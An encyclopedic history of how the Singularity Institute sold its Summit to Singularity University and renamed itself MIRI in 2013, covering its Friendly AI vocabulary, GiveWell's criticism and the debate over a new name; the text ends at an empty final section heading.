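# The Singularity Institute's 2013 renaming as MIRI and its move from "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

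## The Singularity Institute and its vocabulary, 2000 to 2011

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence. In December 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute, it sold its annual conference and its brand to Singularity University, a separate teaching organisation. It took its present name on 30 January 2013, but kept calling its subject "Friendly AI" until December 2014, when it published a research agenda that used the word "aligned" instead.

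### Founding and stated purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. At the start of that year, Yudkowsky (2000) had defined the Singularity in *The Plan to Singularity* as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He planned to achieve it with a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own design until it could decide what to do next. When the Institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching such a program.

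The Institute described its purpose in three different ways on its annual US tax return, the Form 990, before 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From 2000 to 2006 the stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 to 2009 it was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and to foster a research community around general AI and "Safe and Friendly" AI. From 2010 to 2012 it was to develop "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", to support a research community, and otherwise to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

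Each new wording was slightly less ambitious, moving from creating the machine to working out its theory. The 2007 wording coincided with Ben Goertzel's arrival as director of research. Goertzel ran OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, which the Institute helped fund in 2008. He left the post in 2010, after the Institute lost interest in OpenCog, and the more theoretical wording dates from that year.

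None of the three statements of purpose contained the word "singularity", though it was in the Institute's name. "Friendly" was the main adjective in 2000, appeared alongside "safe" in 2007, and was gone by 2010. Staff kept using "Friendly" in their research for about four years after the Institute dropped it from its official purpose.

### Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length work that the Institute published on 15 June 2001, was the main text on the subject. It defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covered all systems at or above that level because Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to pass far beyond human ability, perhaps within weeks or hours. He therefore ruled out any method that relied on the AI having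 limited intelligence or believing something false, since he thought it would work for a while and then fail. He also argued that designers should assume nobody could restrain the AI by force. He compared this caution to designing a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

In the glossary, he gave "Friendly AI" three meanings: a field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is currently Friendly.

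Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for whatever external behaviour a human would roughly call friendly, though an ordinary reader might take the word to describe a feeling or an intention. He chose the term to avoid committing himself to any inner mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship, so that rival design methods could all count as work on the same problem. In his view, even a rule of picking whichever option came first in alphabetical order would be "an excellent and entirely acceptable decision system" if it somehow produced Friendly behaviour and went on doing so as the AI rewrote itself. Good intentions were not enough, because an otherwise Friendly AI that was mistaken about the facts could still commit what he called a "failure of Friendliness".

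Most of the book is nonetheless about the AI's internal workings. He argued that, as far as anyone knew, a mind could behave coherently only by modelling the world and the results of its actions, so those results depended on its goals and reasoning. He divided the work into getting particular decisions right (content), building an AI that could learn what was right (acquisition), and building an AI that wanted to learn it (structure). Only structure was specific to Friendly AI. For this part, he proposed an AI that treated its highest goals as probable hypotheses about Friendliness and the programmers' statements as evidence. Such an AI would have a reason to accept correction, because a correction would tell it more about what it was trying to achieve.

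He was more tentative about content. His working assumption was that a Friendly AI would cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration, and would try to fulfil people's requests. Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more ambitious answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, usually shortened to CEV. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to everybody. The AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be, and would act on it where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

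Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one in 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for humanity's extrapolated wishes to forbid something than to require it. If the wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

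CEV became the best-known proposal in Friendly AI, although Yudkowsky opened the paper by warning readers against dwelling on the subject. The hard part, he wrote, was giving an AI any target that did not automatically wipe out the human species. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Until somebody solved that problem, the designer's wishes would not affect the outcome, and he compared debating them to planning the victory party before the revolution. But "all attention tends to focus on that which is easiest to argue about", and people can easily argue about what humanity would want if it were wiser. People who met Friendly AI through CEV could reasonably take it for a branch of moral philosophy, although Yudkowsky thought the philosophical question could wait.

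### What "singularity" meant

The Institute's other term, "Singularity", was harder to define. *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) quoted the organisation's explanation that the Singularity was the creation of smarter-than-human minds through AI, brain enhancement or direct links between brains and computers. The organisation said the name came by analogy with the centre of a black hole, where physics breaks down, just as our model of the future breaks down once it contains minds smarter than ours. This explanation already combined an event with a claim about the limits of prediction.

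By September 2007 Yudkowsky thought the confusion bad enough to need sorting out. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought:

| School | What it holds in its strong form | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds design still smarter ones, each improvement setting off more than one further improvement, until the process hits physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |
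| Accelerating change | Technology improves along smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Nobody can predict what happens after the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, because that would take an equally smart mind | Vernor Vinge |

The three schools support one another in milder versions, but these strong versions conflict. The event-horizon school considers it impossible to forecast computer chips in 2099 by extending today's trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Such a forecast is also too slow for the intelligence-explosion school, which expects progress to speed up sharply once machines do the designing. Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, coined the term "the Singularity" in the event-horizon sense.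 The Institute's reason for existing, however, was the intelligence explosion, an older idea. According to MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Good gave the process that name, and later authors called it "the Singularity".

By then the public mostly knew the word from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 best-seller, *The Singularity Is Near*. He used it to mean a future period of technological change so rapid that it would transform human life irreversibly. He also dated steps towards it, predicting that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test by conversing like a human. An attendee of a 2006 conference on the subject later described Kurzweil as perhaps the idea's most visible exponent, in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006).

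The Institute helped put him there. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) circulated the press release for that conference, which the Institute had announced jointly with Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program. The release introduced the Singularity as the "creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates", which combines two of the three senses. It quoted Kurzweil first, with his own definition and dates, and Yudkowsky's question about how to shape the "intelligence explosion" came near the end.

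### The Singularity Summit and Singularity University

That conference was the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Kurzweil gave the keynote, and his website, KurzweilAI.net, co-sponsored the event with the Institute and Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. The website had already published the Institute's introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?*, in May 2001.

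Accounts differ on who founded the Summit. At the time, Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, corrected a blogger who had called the Institute the driving force behind it. He wrote that it was a Stanford event that the Institute only co-sponsored (Fight Aging!, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*). MIRI's *Singularity Summit* later named MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. By December 2012, Singularity University was crediting only Kurzweil and Thiel.

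The Institute ran the Summit from 2007. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that about 600 people attended that year's event at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. In 2008 the Summit moved to San Jose and the Institute began charging admission. The Summit then alternated between New York (2009 and 2011) and San Francisco (2010 and 2012). By 2011 attendance was around 1,000.

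Kurzweil appeared on the programme of the Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. In its press release for the 2009 meeting in New York, the Singularity Institute (2009) quoted him calling it "the premier conference on the Singularity". The programme was broad, and little of it concerned the Institute's own subject. Of the 24 sessions that MIRI lists for 2011, only Yudkowsky's talk on the field's open problems has "Friendly AI" in its title. Other sessions covered regenerative medicine, the history of Bayes' theorem, swarms of robots and a Russian immortality project, and the quiz champion Ken Jennings spoke about computers that "think".

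Late in the 2000s Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University, and by 2012 he was its Chancellor. Two organisations now had "Singularity" in their names, and Kurzweil, a founder of one, was the star speaker at the other's main public event. His meaning of the word was far closer to what Singularity University taught about fast-moving technology than to the Institute's worry about a single self-improving AI.

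### The Institute in 2011

By early 2011 research was only one of the Institute's activities, and arguably not the largest. In February Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff and recorded that Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality (Karnofsky 2011). Michael Vassar, the president, was planning an expert panel to make sense of the literature on subjects such as diet and nutrition. Others were trying to publish in academic venues, and a group of visiting fellows was working on models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations.

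The list already included the theoretical question that most resembles MIRI's later work, which was how to build something that can keep rewriting its own code while holding to one overall goal. But the staff said they were still laying "the basic groundwork" for a Friendly AI project, which might one day cost several million dollars a year. Their whole budget was about $500,000. Income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel.

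Karnofsky accepted much of the argument about AI risk but doubted the organisation. He saw few publications and nothing he considered impressive. The staff replied that they had often changed direction, and that publishing widely useful insights into general AI could work against their mission. Both replies are coherent, but neither gave outsiders much evidence for judging the organisation.

The Institute did have an audience through LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion about reasoning that Yudkowsky had started in February 2009, seeded with his earlier blog posts. By 2011 the site had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, and the Institute recruited from it. Rationality training developed alongside the site, with a "Minicamp" and a "Boot Camp" in 2011. The Summit had also begun to cover its costs. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011), an outside review of the Institute's tax returns,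 found that it ran a surplus in 2010. He concluded that losing the Summit "would be a blow to ensuring a safe future".

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 set out three core strategies, the first of which was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory. To concentrate on that research, the Institute proposed to hand rationality training to another organisation. Yudkowsky was to finish his books and return to the research. With an extra $500,000 a year, the Institute would hire two more full-time researchers.

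The Institute planned to keep the Summit, find corporate sponsors for it and perhaps expand it abroad. It listed the Summit among its top priorities for 2011 and 2012, together with research on "creating a positive singularity". The plan did not propose changing the organisation's name. Vassar signed the covering letter as president. That November Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April, became executive director.

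## Why the Institute considered a new name in 2012

Muehlhauser had run the Singularity Institute for about six months when GiveWell publicly criticised it at length. The charity evaluator had begun to consider giving opportunities of any kind, and people kept asking it about the Institute. On 11 May 2012, GiveWell's Karnofsky explained in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. Less than six weeks later, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers to suggest a new name for the organisation. His request did not mention the criticism, and none of Karnofsky's complaints was about the name, but both posts dealt with the Institute's failure to persuade outsiders whose support it wanted.

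### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make a Friendly AI safe by theory alone. He imagined that the Institute had built an AI far more intelligent than people, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument that its goals were Friendly. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

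Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". A tool works out the best action and shows it to the user, who decides whether to take it, as Google Maps does with routes. An "agent" works out the best action and then carries it out. He argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so advanced AI probably could too, and people could then use it to study how to build a safe agent. He thought the Institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, and so encouraged the more dangerous approach.

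His remaining objection was that the Institute's picture of the future was too specific. He argued that programmers judged the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how helpful it was, so an AI might become friendly in the course of becoming capable. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the contrast between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. Because he objected to the concept itself, a better word for it would not have answered him.

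Karnofsky admitted that these arguments fell short of a tight case, partly because he found the Institute's own arguments too vague to refute. His doubts about the organisation were more concrete:

- **Endorsements.** Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had found no statement on record in which either agreed with the Institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they might support the Institute because of the Singularity Summit.
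- **Feedback.** The Institute had few ways of finding out whether it was any good. It had passed up chances to produce something that outsiders would recognise as impressive, such as a commercial product, and its stated goals were either basic ("design a new website") or vague ("publish more papers").
- **Rationality.** Staff and supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people. Karnofsky saw no evidence for this in their achievements, and thought the belief made them too quick to dismiss critics.
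- **Activities.** The core staff still seemed to give more time to LessWrong, rationality training and popular books than to Friendly AI theory.
- **Theft.** In 2009 the Institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080, and had never explained it publicly to his satisfaction.

He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than donating. Donors who cared about preventing human extinction could put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations. He made an exception for the new leadership, which he thought more open and more willing to test itself.

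### The Institute's replies

Muehlhauser had read a draft and largely agreed with the criticism of the organisation. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the Institute's leaders disagreed about why it had been so badly run. Yudkowsky argued that the recent improvements had required more money. Muehlhauser replied that many of them had cost very little. He had no management experience, and had mostly read what experts advised, consulted people who had solved the same problem, and done what they said. When he called the Institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

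Yudkowsky then clarified that he was not blaming a lack of funds. He wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not managed to either. Donations had kept it going until it could hire Muehlhauser.

Muehlhauser (2012) published his full answer, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, on 10 July. He conceded that the Institute's arguments were often vague, and that it lacked impressive endorsements because it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought its leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development". Two former employees had committed the theft, and the Institute had won judgments ordering them to repay all the money but had recovered only several thousand dollars. At least three staff members now checked the accounts.

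He defended the time the Institute had spent on LessWrong and the Summit. He argued that a Friendly AI research team would need much more money and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the Institute first had to build a community that could supply both. He also thought it would be easier to reform the Institute than to replace it, since it already had donors and experience. But he acknowledged that it had acquired "some bad reputation", which a new organisation would not start with.

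On theoretical questions, Muehlhauser relied mainly on a separate reply by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that a tool could go wrong in ways its designers had not noticed, and that finding those flaws took the same expertise whether the AI was a tool or an agent. Muehlhauser therefore described the members of a Friendly AI team as experts on "the consequences of mathematical objects for things humans value". This description was broad enough to answer much of Karnofsky's second and third objections, since such experts would not be committed to one design or one forecast, but newcomers could not have guessed it from the word "Friendly".

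### Muehlhauser's request for names

Three weeks before that reply, on 19 June, Muehlhauser had posted *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”* (2012). It began with a story about a potential supporter who came across the Institute's website and, unsure whether to take it seriously, sent the Institute's short summary of its views to an AI researcher. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves of accelerating change. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and Muehlhauser concluded that the researcher had seen the word "Singularity" and read no further. A friend of his in Britain never used the word when talking about AI risk, because the people he knew thought the accelerating-change idea "a bit mental".

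Muehlhauser blamed Kurzweil's best-seller for the confusion and wondered how many capable people the Institute was losing as a result. He expected LessWrong readers to be attached to "Singularity" and accepted that technical writers still often used it to mean an intelligence explosion. He did not think either was a strong reason to keep it. He said the idea of a new name had not originally been his, but did not say whose it was.

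In his July reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser wrote that many people also mistakenly thought the Institute's case depended on a "hard takeoff", the sudden leap past human ability that Yudkowsky expected. He found the mistake understandable because "we call ourselves the 'Singularity Institute'". He argued that the case required only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that people could improve the odds by starting work now. Even without an intelligence explosion, someone who had built one human-level AI could copy it onto billions of existing computers.

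The old name therefore led people who took "singularity" in Kurzweil's sense to misunderstand what the Institute studied, and people who took it in the Institute's own sense to think its case was narrower than it was. Explaining on the website which singularity it meant might have helped the first group, but would have reinforced the second group's mistake.

Muehlhauser offered four alternatives, "without trying too hard", and readers soon found something wrong with each:

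| Name | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Center for AI Safety | It described the work most accurately | "Safety" sounded juvenile to some, and one reader thought of lobbying for safety regulations |
| The I. J. Good Institute | It sounded the most prestigious | Few outsiders had heard of Good, and some would assume that he had founded it |
| Beneficial Architectures Research | One reader thought "architectures" informative about how algorithms fit together | It sounded like research on buildings |
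| A.I. Impacts Research | Newcomers could easily understand it | It read like a sentence and did not say what the organisation wanted |

He planned to gather names and then market-test them. The Institute had recently used a similar method to name its rationality-training offshoot. *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!* asked readers for ideas, and one of them suggested the winning name, Center for Applied Rationality.

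"We almost certainly won't change our name within the next year," Muehlhauser wrote. In the second half of that same June, according to Timelines, the Institute began redirecting its old web address, singinst.org, to singularity.org. Joshua Fox (2013), who had followed the Institute since 2005, recalled in *The Singularity Wars* that he used to type siai.org by mistake instead of the old address and reach the Self Insurance Association of Illinois. The Institute would have had little reason to move to singularity.org if it was about to drop the word "singularity", so Muehlhauser's forecast was probably sincere, but it was wrong. The Institute became MIRI a little over seven months later.

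### The debate among readers

Most of the serious suggestions stated the organisation's purpose, and Center for AI Safety was the favourite. Some readers preferred "AI risk reduction", and one said "safety" made them think of parents telling children to fasten their seat belts. A more substantial objection was that "AI safety" was too broad, since it would naturally include the safety of self-driving cars, which the Institute did not work on. The reader who pressed this point was openly hostile and accused the Institute of disguising itself to attract donations. Others asked the moderators to step in, but one of them agreed that a vaguer name could look suspicious, because most people took "AI" to mean the specialised programs that already existed.

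Another proposal was to leave the Institute's purpose out of its name. Its advocate thought that words like "safety" and "friendliness" would remind newcomers of Hollywood films, and wanted a name that suggested advanced technical research and perhaps a link with a university, such as Center for Advanced AI Research. A name like this would have drawn less ridicule, but it fitted an organisation that built AI as well as one concerned about its risks, and somebody replied that it might frighten people concerned about AI risk. The Institute eventually chose a name of this kind.

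Supporters of "Friendly" proposed an Institute for Friendly Artificial Intelligence and a Center for Friendly Artificial Intelligence Research (CFAIR). Several readers objected that outsiders would misunderstand the technical term, or that it would make the organisation look unsophisticated. A defender answered that the word's ordinary meaning was close enough to give a layman a useful idea of the work. The reply was that a layman might instead imagine research into androids that make friends with people, or some sort of therapy. Another reader pointed out that everyone was guessing, and suggested asking some laymen.

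The readers were giving opinions on a name for the organisation, and nobody proposed that researchers stop using "Friendly AI" among themselves. But their objections show that, two and a half years before the Institute gave up the term, people who knew its technical meaning already worried about how it sounded to everyone else.

Part of the case for keeping "Singularity" was that the name was well known and set the Institute apart from the many academic institutes with "artificial intelligence" in their titles. It also attracted people interested in accelerating change, some of whom were clever, comfortable with strange ideas and willing to think about the far future. One reader believed Louie Helm, the Institute's director of development, had discovered the Institute that way.

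Other readers questioned the evidence. One called a new name an "expensive and risky move on the basis of mere anecdote", and suggested adding a line such as "Pioneering safe-AI research" to the website. The same reader pointed out that the summary sent to the AI researcher said AI would "snowball, creating a cascade of self-improvements", which could easily sound like accelerating change, so the researcher might have read the summary after all. The sceptics might also have dismissed the Institute under any name, since many of its other claims seemed at least as far-fetched as a singularity.

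The evidence was thin. Muehlhauser's examples were the AI researcher and the British friend, and a commenter added a prestigious academic who had dismissed the Institute out of hand because of its name. Nobody had counted such cases, and LessWrong readers were a poor sample of the outsiders the Institute hoped to reach. Counting would have been difficult, though, because people put off by the name seldom wrote in to say so. The supporter in Muehlhauser's story was unusual because he asked for a second opinion and passed on the answer.

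The argument for dropping "Singularity" was public almost six months before the sale to Singularity University, so the sale cannot have created the wish for a new name. It may, however, explain why the Institute acted sooner than Muehlhauser had predicted.

One reader had already suggested moving most of the staff to a new organisation devoted to AI risk, while the Singularity Institute kept its name and went on running the Summit. This reader knew at least one person who had thought the Summit was all the Institute did. Another reader liked the idea but pointed out that the Summit provided much of the Institute's revenue. The first reader agreed, and hoped that "sufficiently clever lawyering" would let the money keep coming.

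## The sale to Singularity University and the choice of the name MIRI

The Institute sold the Summit, which was a simpler way to make money from it than legal maneuvering. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (SU) announced that it had bought the conference and that the Singularity Institute would continue under another name.

SU approached the Institute about acquiring the Summit in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). Only months earlier, the Institute had proposed in its strategic plan to keep the conference. In mid-2012 the Institute decided to negotiate and provisionally decided to do less outreach, according to the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

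SU's offer for the Summit was therefore about six months old when Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers to suggest names on 19 June 2012. Although the sale came later, SU's interest may have helped to prompt his request. His prediction that the Institute would almost certainly keep its name for another year suggests that SU had not yet asked for the name, or that he did not expect the deal to go through.

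### What SU bought

Singularity University (2012) announced that it would acquire the conference and "the Singularity Institute brand", including singularity.org. The Institute would continue "under a new brand to be determined" and would help produce the Summit in some later years. SU planned a bigger Summit organized around the eight subjects it taught, including "AI and Robotics", energy, medicine, nanotechnology and design.

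The Institute described the same agreement differently. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that the Institute would change its name "to reduce brand confusion", and did not mention selling a brand or a web address. Both descriptions can be true, since a buyer pays for a name partly to stop others using it. But they differ on how much choice the Institute had. If SU had bought the name, the Institute had to find another one even if nobody had confused the two organisations.

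Muehlhauser came closer to SU's description a month later, when he wrote that the deal gave SU "a key asset in the singularity brand space". He credited Vassar, the former president, with building the Summit into something worth buying. He compared the sale to a successful "exit", start-up founders' term for selling their company at a profit.

Fox's *The Singularity Wars* presents the sale as an example of the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if two parties can negotiate easily, a disputed right will end up with whichever of them values it more. The evidence fits this reading, since the word "Singularity" suited what SU taught, while the Institute's director had come to see it as a handicap.

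He was more diplomatic in SU's press release, where he said that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000. He did not repeat his complaint about the best-seller by Kurzweil, SU's Chancellor.

### The price and the use of the money

Neither organisation gave the price when it announced the sale. Muehlhauser described the proceeds only as "a sizable chunk of funding". MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its tax returns and, from 2012 onwards, its accountants' reports. The 2014 return contains a figure that may be from the sale.

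Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* reproduces data from that return, including a five-year table of income. The table shows $1,000,268 of investment income for 2012, against $11 for 2011. The Institute began 2012 with total assets of $439,304, which could hardly have earned a million dollars in a year, so the money probably came from a sale of some kind. But the table does not name the Summit or SU, and other figures fit badly:

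- The Institute's total revenue for 2012 was $1,633,946. The table counts $1,057,440 of gifts for that year, which leaves about $577,000 for everything else, including Summit tickets.
- The Institute's total assets at the end of December 2012 were $758,388. If SU had paid a million dollars when the deal closed that month, the Institute would have had to spend about a quarter of it within weeks.
- The table is not reliable even for gifts. It shows $1,617,844 for 2013, while the summary of the same return gives $1,329,419.

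SU may have paid in instalments. Until 2014 the organisation counted income only when the money arrived, so later payments would appear in later years. The return does show $388,682 of investment income for 2013. According to the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), that year MIRI also received a large gift of the cryptocurrency XRP, which then rose sharply in value. Some of the investment income may be profit from selling it. The tax data are consistent with a price from a few hundred thousand dollars to about a million.

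The Institute also gave up the Summit's regular income, which had come chiefly from tickets. Between 2010 and 2014 the organisation took in $744,108 from its own activities, the category that covers admission fees, and all but about $8,000 of that came before 2013. Some of the total may have come from rationality training, but the Summit was the only large event the Institute ran every year.

The Institute set most of the sale money aside for a "Friendly AI team" and told supporters that the money would not pay for daily operations. On the day of the sale it also opened a fundraiser in which, according to MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), several donors promised to match gifts up to $115,000. The Institute therefore had a practical reason to stress how it would use the sale money, since other donors might have given less to an organisation that seemed newly rich. The fundraiser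 reached its target by 20 January.

Muehlhauser summed up the change of direction as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that twelve years of building a movement had produced enough supporters and potential researchers, and that the Institute now needed money to hire the researchers. The Institute was giving up the term "Singularity" and attaching its other old term, "Friendly AI", to the fund that would pay for its future work.

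### The reasons given on 30 January 2013

The Institute announced its new name in a short post on 30 January. It first mentioned the sale, saying it had agreed with SU to change its name "to avoid brand confusion". MIRI said it chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after "much discussion and market research".

Brand confusion explains why the Institute needed a new name. Any name without "Singularity" in it would have satisfied SU, including the Center for AI Safety, the favourite of LessWrong readers in June, so the choice of MIRI depended on the other reasons.

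Market research was the most important reason for the choice of name. MIRI expected people to complain that the new name did not describe its work in any detail, and replied that its research had shown this to be "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The post did not give the number of people MIRI had asked, the questions or the names that had done worse. The finding is plausible, because mathematicians have to explain their employer's name to colleagues who may think the danger imaginary. MIRI had just announced that it wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, so their opinion mattered more to it than the general public's.

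In June, Muehlhauser had worried about a different group, outsiders who were deciding whether to take the Institute seriously. A vague name would not put them off, but they would not learn from it what the Institute did.

Researchers had also warned MIRI that an organisation's work can change over time, so its name should be very general. The Institute's activities had changed a good deal since 2000, which partly supports this advice. But the word "Singularity" still suited its work, although the public had come to use the word for something else. A general name protects an organisation only against changes in its own work.

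MIRI argued that universities and independent institutes had learned to choose general names long ago. It gave five examples:

- the Center for Intelligent Systems at the University of California, Berkeley
- the Stanford AI Laboratory
- the Santa Fe Institute
- the Institute for Advanced Study
- the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology

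The comparison is weaker than it looks, because these places have general names to match their general work. Stanford's laboratory houses people working on many kinds of AI for many reasons, whereas MIRI had one mission, which the post repeated: "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society." Universities also give specific names to centres with a specific purpose. Fox mentioned two whose subjects were close to MIRI's, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The Cambridge name is at least as blunt as "Center for AI Safety" would have been.

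MIRI also said that its new name was easy to spell and pronounce. This was true of the acronym, and the Institute's earlier abbreviations had been awkward. But MIRI had not been able to acquire miri.org, so its website moved to intelligence.org, an address people could not guess from the name.

The last reason was that the name reflected "shifting priorities toward more technical research". "Research Institute" suggests technical work, and the organisation had just parted with the Summit and its rationality training, the two activities that had most obscured its research. But one LessWrong reader pointed out that the new name sounded technical and the old one futuristic, while the same people were doing the same things. That was largely true on 30 January, when the name described what MIRI intended to become.

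### What the general name left out

Fox liked the new name but thought it "perhaps too broad", since it could describe any group doing AI research. The name doesn't show that MIRI was worried about machine intelligence or that it was not in a hurry to create any. Somebody had raised the same objection in June to the name "Center for Advanced AI Research".

The loss may have been small among donors. In its fundraising review, MIRI reported asking almost everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Of about 35 who answered, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he had written earlier. Four more had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his online novel. These people had already learned what MIRI was for and did not need to learn it from the name. The survey could not include anyone who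 saw the name, assumed that MIRI was an ordinary computer science laboratory and moved on. But MIRI found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent time with its ideas, and a more explicit name would probably not have changed that.

Fox suggested an advantage of the new name that MIRI did not mention. He believed that the term "artificial intelligence" had fallen into disrepute when enthusiasm for the field collapsed in the early 1990s. At a software start-up where he had worked, nobody used the phrase even internally, although one founder had a doctorate in computer science and another a master's degree in AI. He thought the rarer term "machine intelligence" had no such stigma, so the Institute had "managed to ditch two taboo words at once". The taboo cannot have been general, because two of the five institutions that MIRI cited as models had "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence"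 in their names. Some LessWrong readers preferred "machine intelligence" because it sounded less worn, or because it suggested general intelligence rather than specialised programs.

### How supporters received the name

Most LessWrong readers who commented on the announcement approved. Several had never liked the old name, which one found clunky and another thought pseudoscientific. One commenter regretted the change but admitted this might be nostalgia. Another had searched for "MIRI" and found a *Star Trek* episode of that name, in which a catastrophe has left only children alive on a planet, and they refuse to believe they are in danger. A member of the organisation replied that the staff had seen the search result but had not read the plot.

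One reader suspected that the Institute was trying to get rid of a bad image. Another replied by quoting the passage about brand confusion, but doubted that the confusion was a real problem or that the change was worth whatever SU had paid. This second reader remembered seeing the mistake online only once, in a British newspaper.

Other commenters described similar confusion. One, who had evidently dealt with outsiders on the Institute's behalf, wrote that almost everybody who did not know both organisations well mixed them up, including nearly every journalist. This person had recently told a man that SU had bought the Summit from the Institute, and the man wrote back to offer a product because he thought the Institute had acquired the Summit. Another commenter had stayed with a friend in the San Francisco Bay Area who claimed to know many people at the Institute, but the commenter had never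 heard of the people the friend named because they were from SU.

These are anecdotes, like those Muehlhauser offered in June, but they are first-hand and they support the reason MIRI gave. Some of the other examples in the discussion do not support it. When one reader mentioned the Singularity Institute in a pub, the response would be "ah, Kurzweil!", and another reader's colleague was reminded of a television episode about uploading minds to computers. The word "singularity" confused these people, and would have done so even if SU had never existed.

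The January announcement left out Muehlhauser's public case against the old name and said that staff and supporters had "positive associations" with it. MIRI had just sold the name and could hardly tell the public that it was a liability.

Fox published *The Singularity Wars* two weeks later to explain the organisations to newcomers. One commenter, FiftyTwo, wrote that the distinctions were still confusing after years of following the subject. Another, Larks, was delighted that the Institute had got rid of the Summit, having found it bizarre to give a stage to people who did not really agree with the Institute. Larks now expected to donate more than if MIRI had kept the Summit.

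Muehlhauser also replied there, under his username lukeprog, and corrected Fox on the links between the two organisations. Fox had listed Kurzweil as a member of the Institute's board for several years up to 2010. Muehlhauser had not been at the Institute then, but he had read the minutes. As far as he could tell, Kurzweil and Emerson, then executive director, had misunderstood each other, and Kurzweil did not know he was on the board for most of the time he was "on" it. Kurzweil may have attended one meeting. Outsiders' confusion of the two organisations is more understandable given that the Institute itself was unsure whether Kurzweil, SU's Chancellor, had sat on its board.

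### What became of the Summit and the web address

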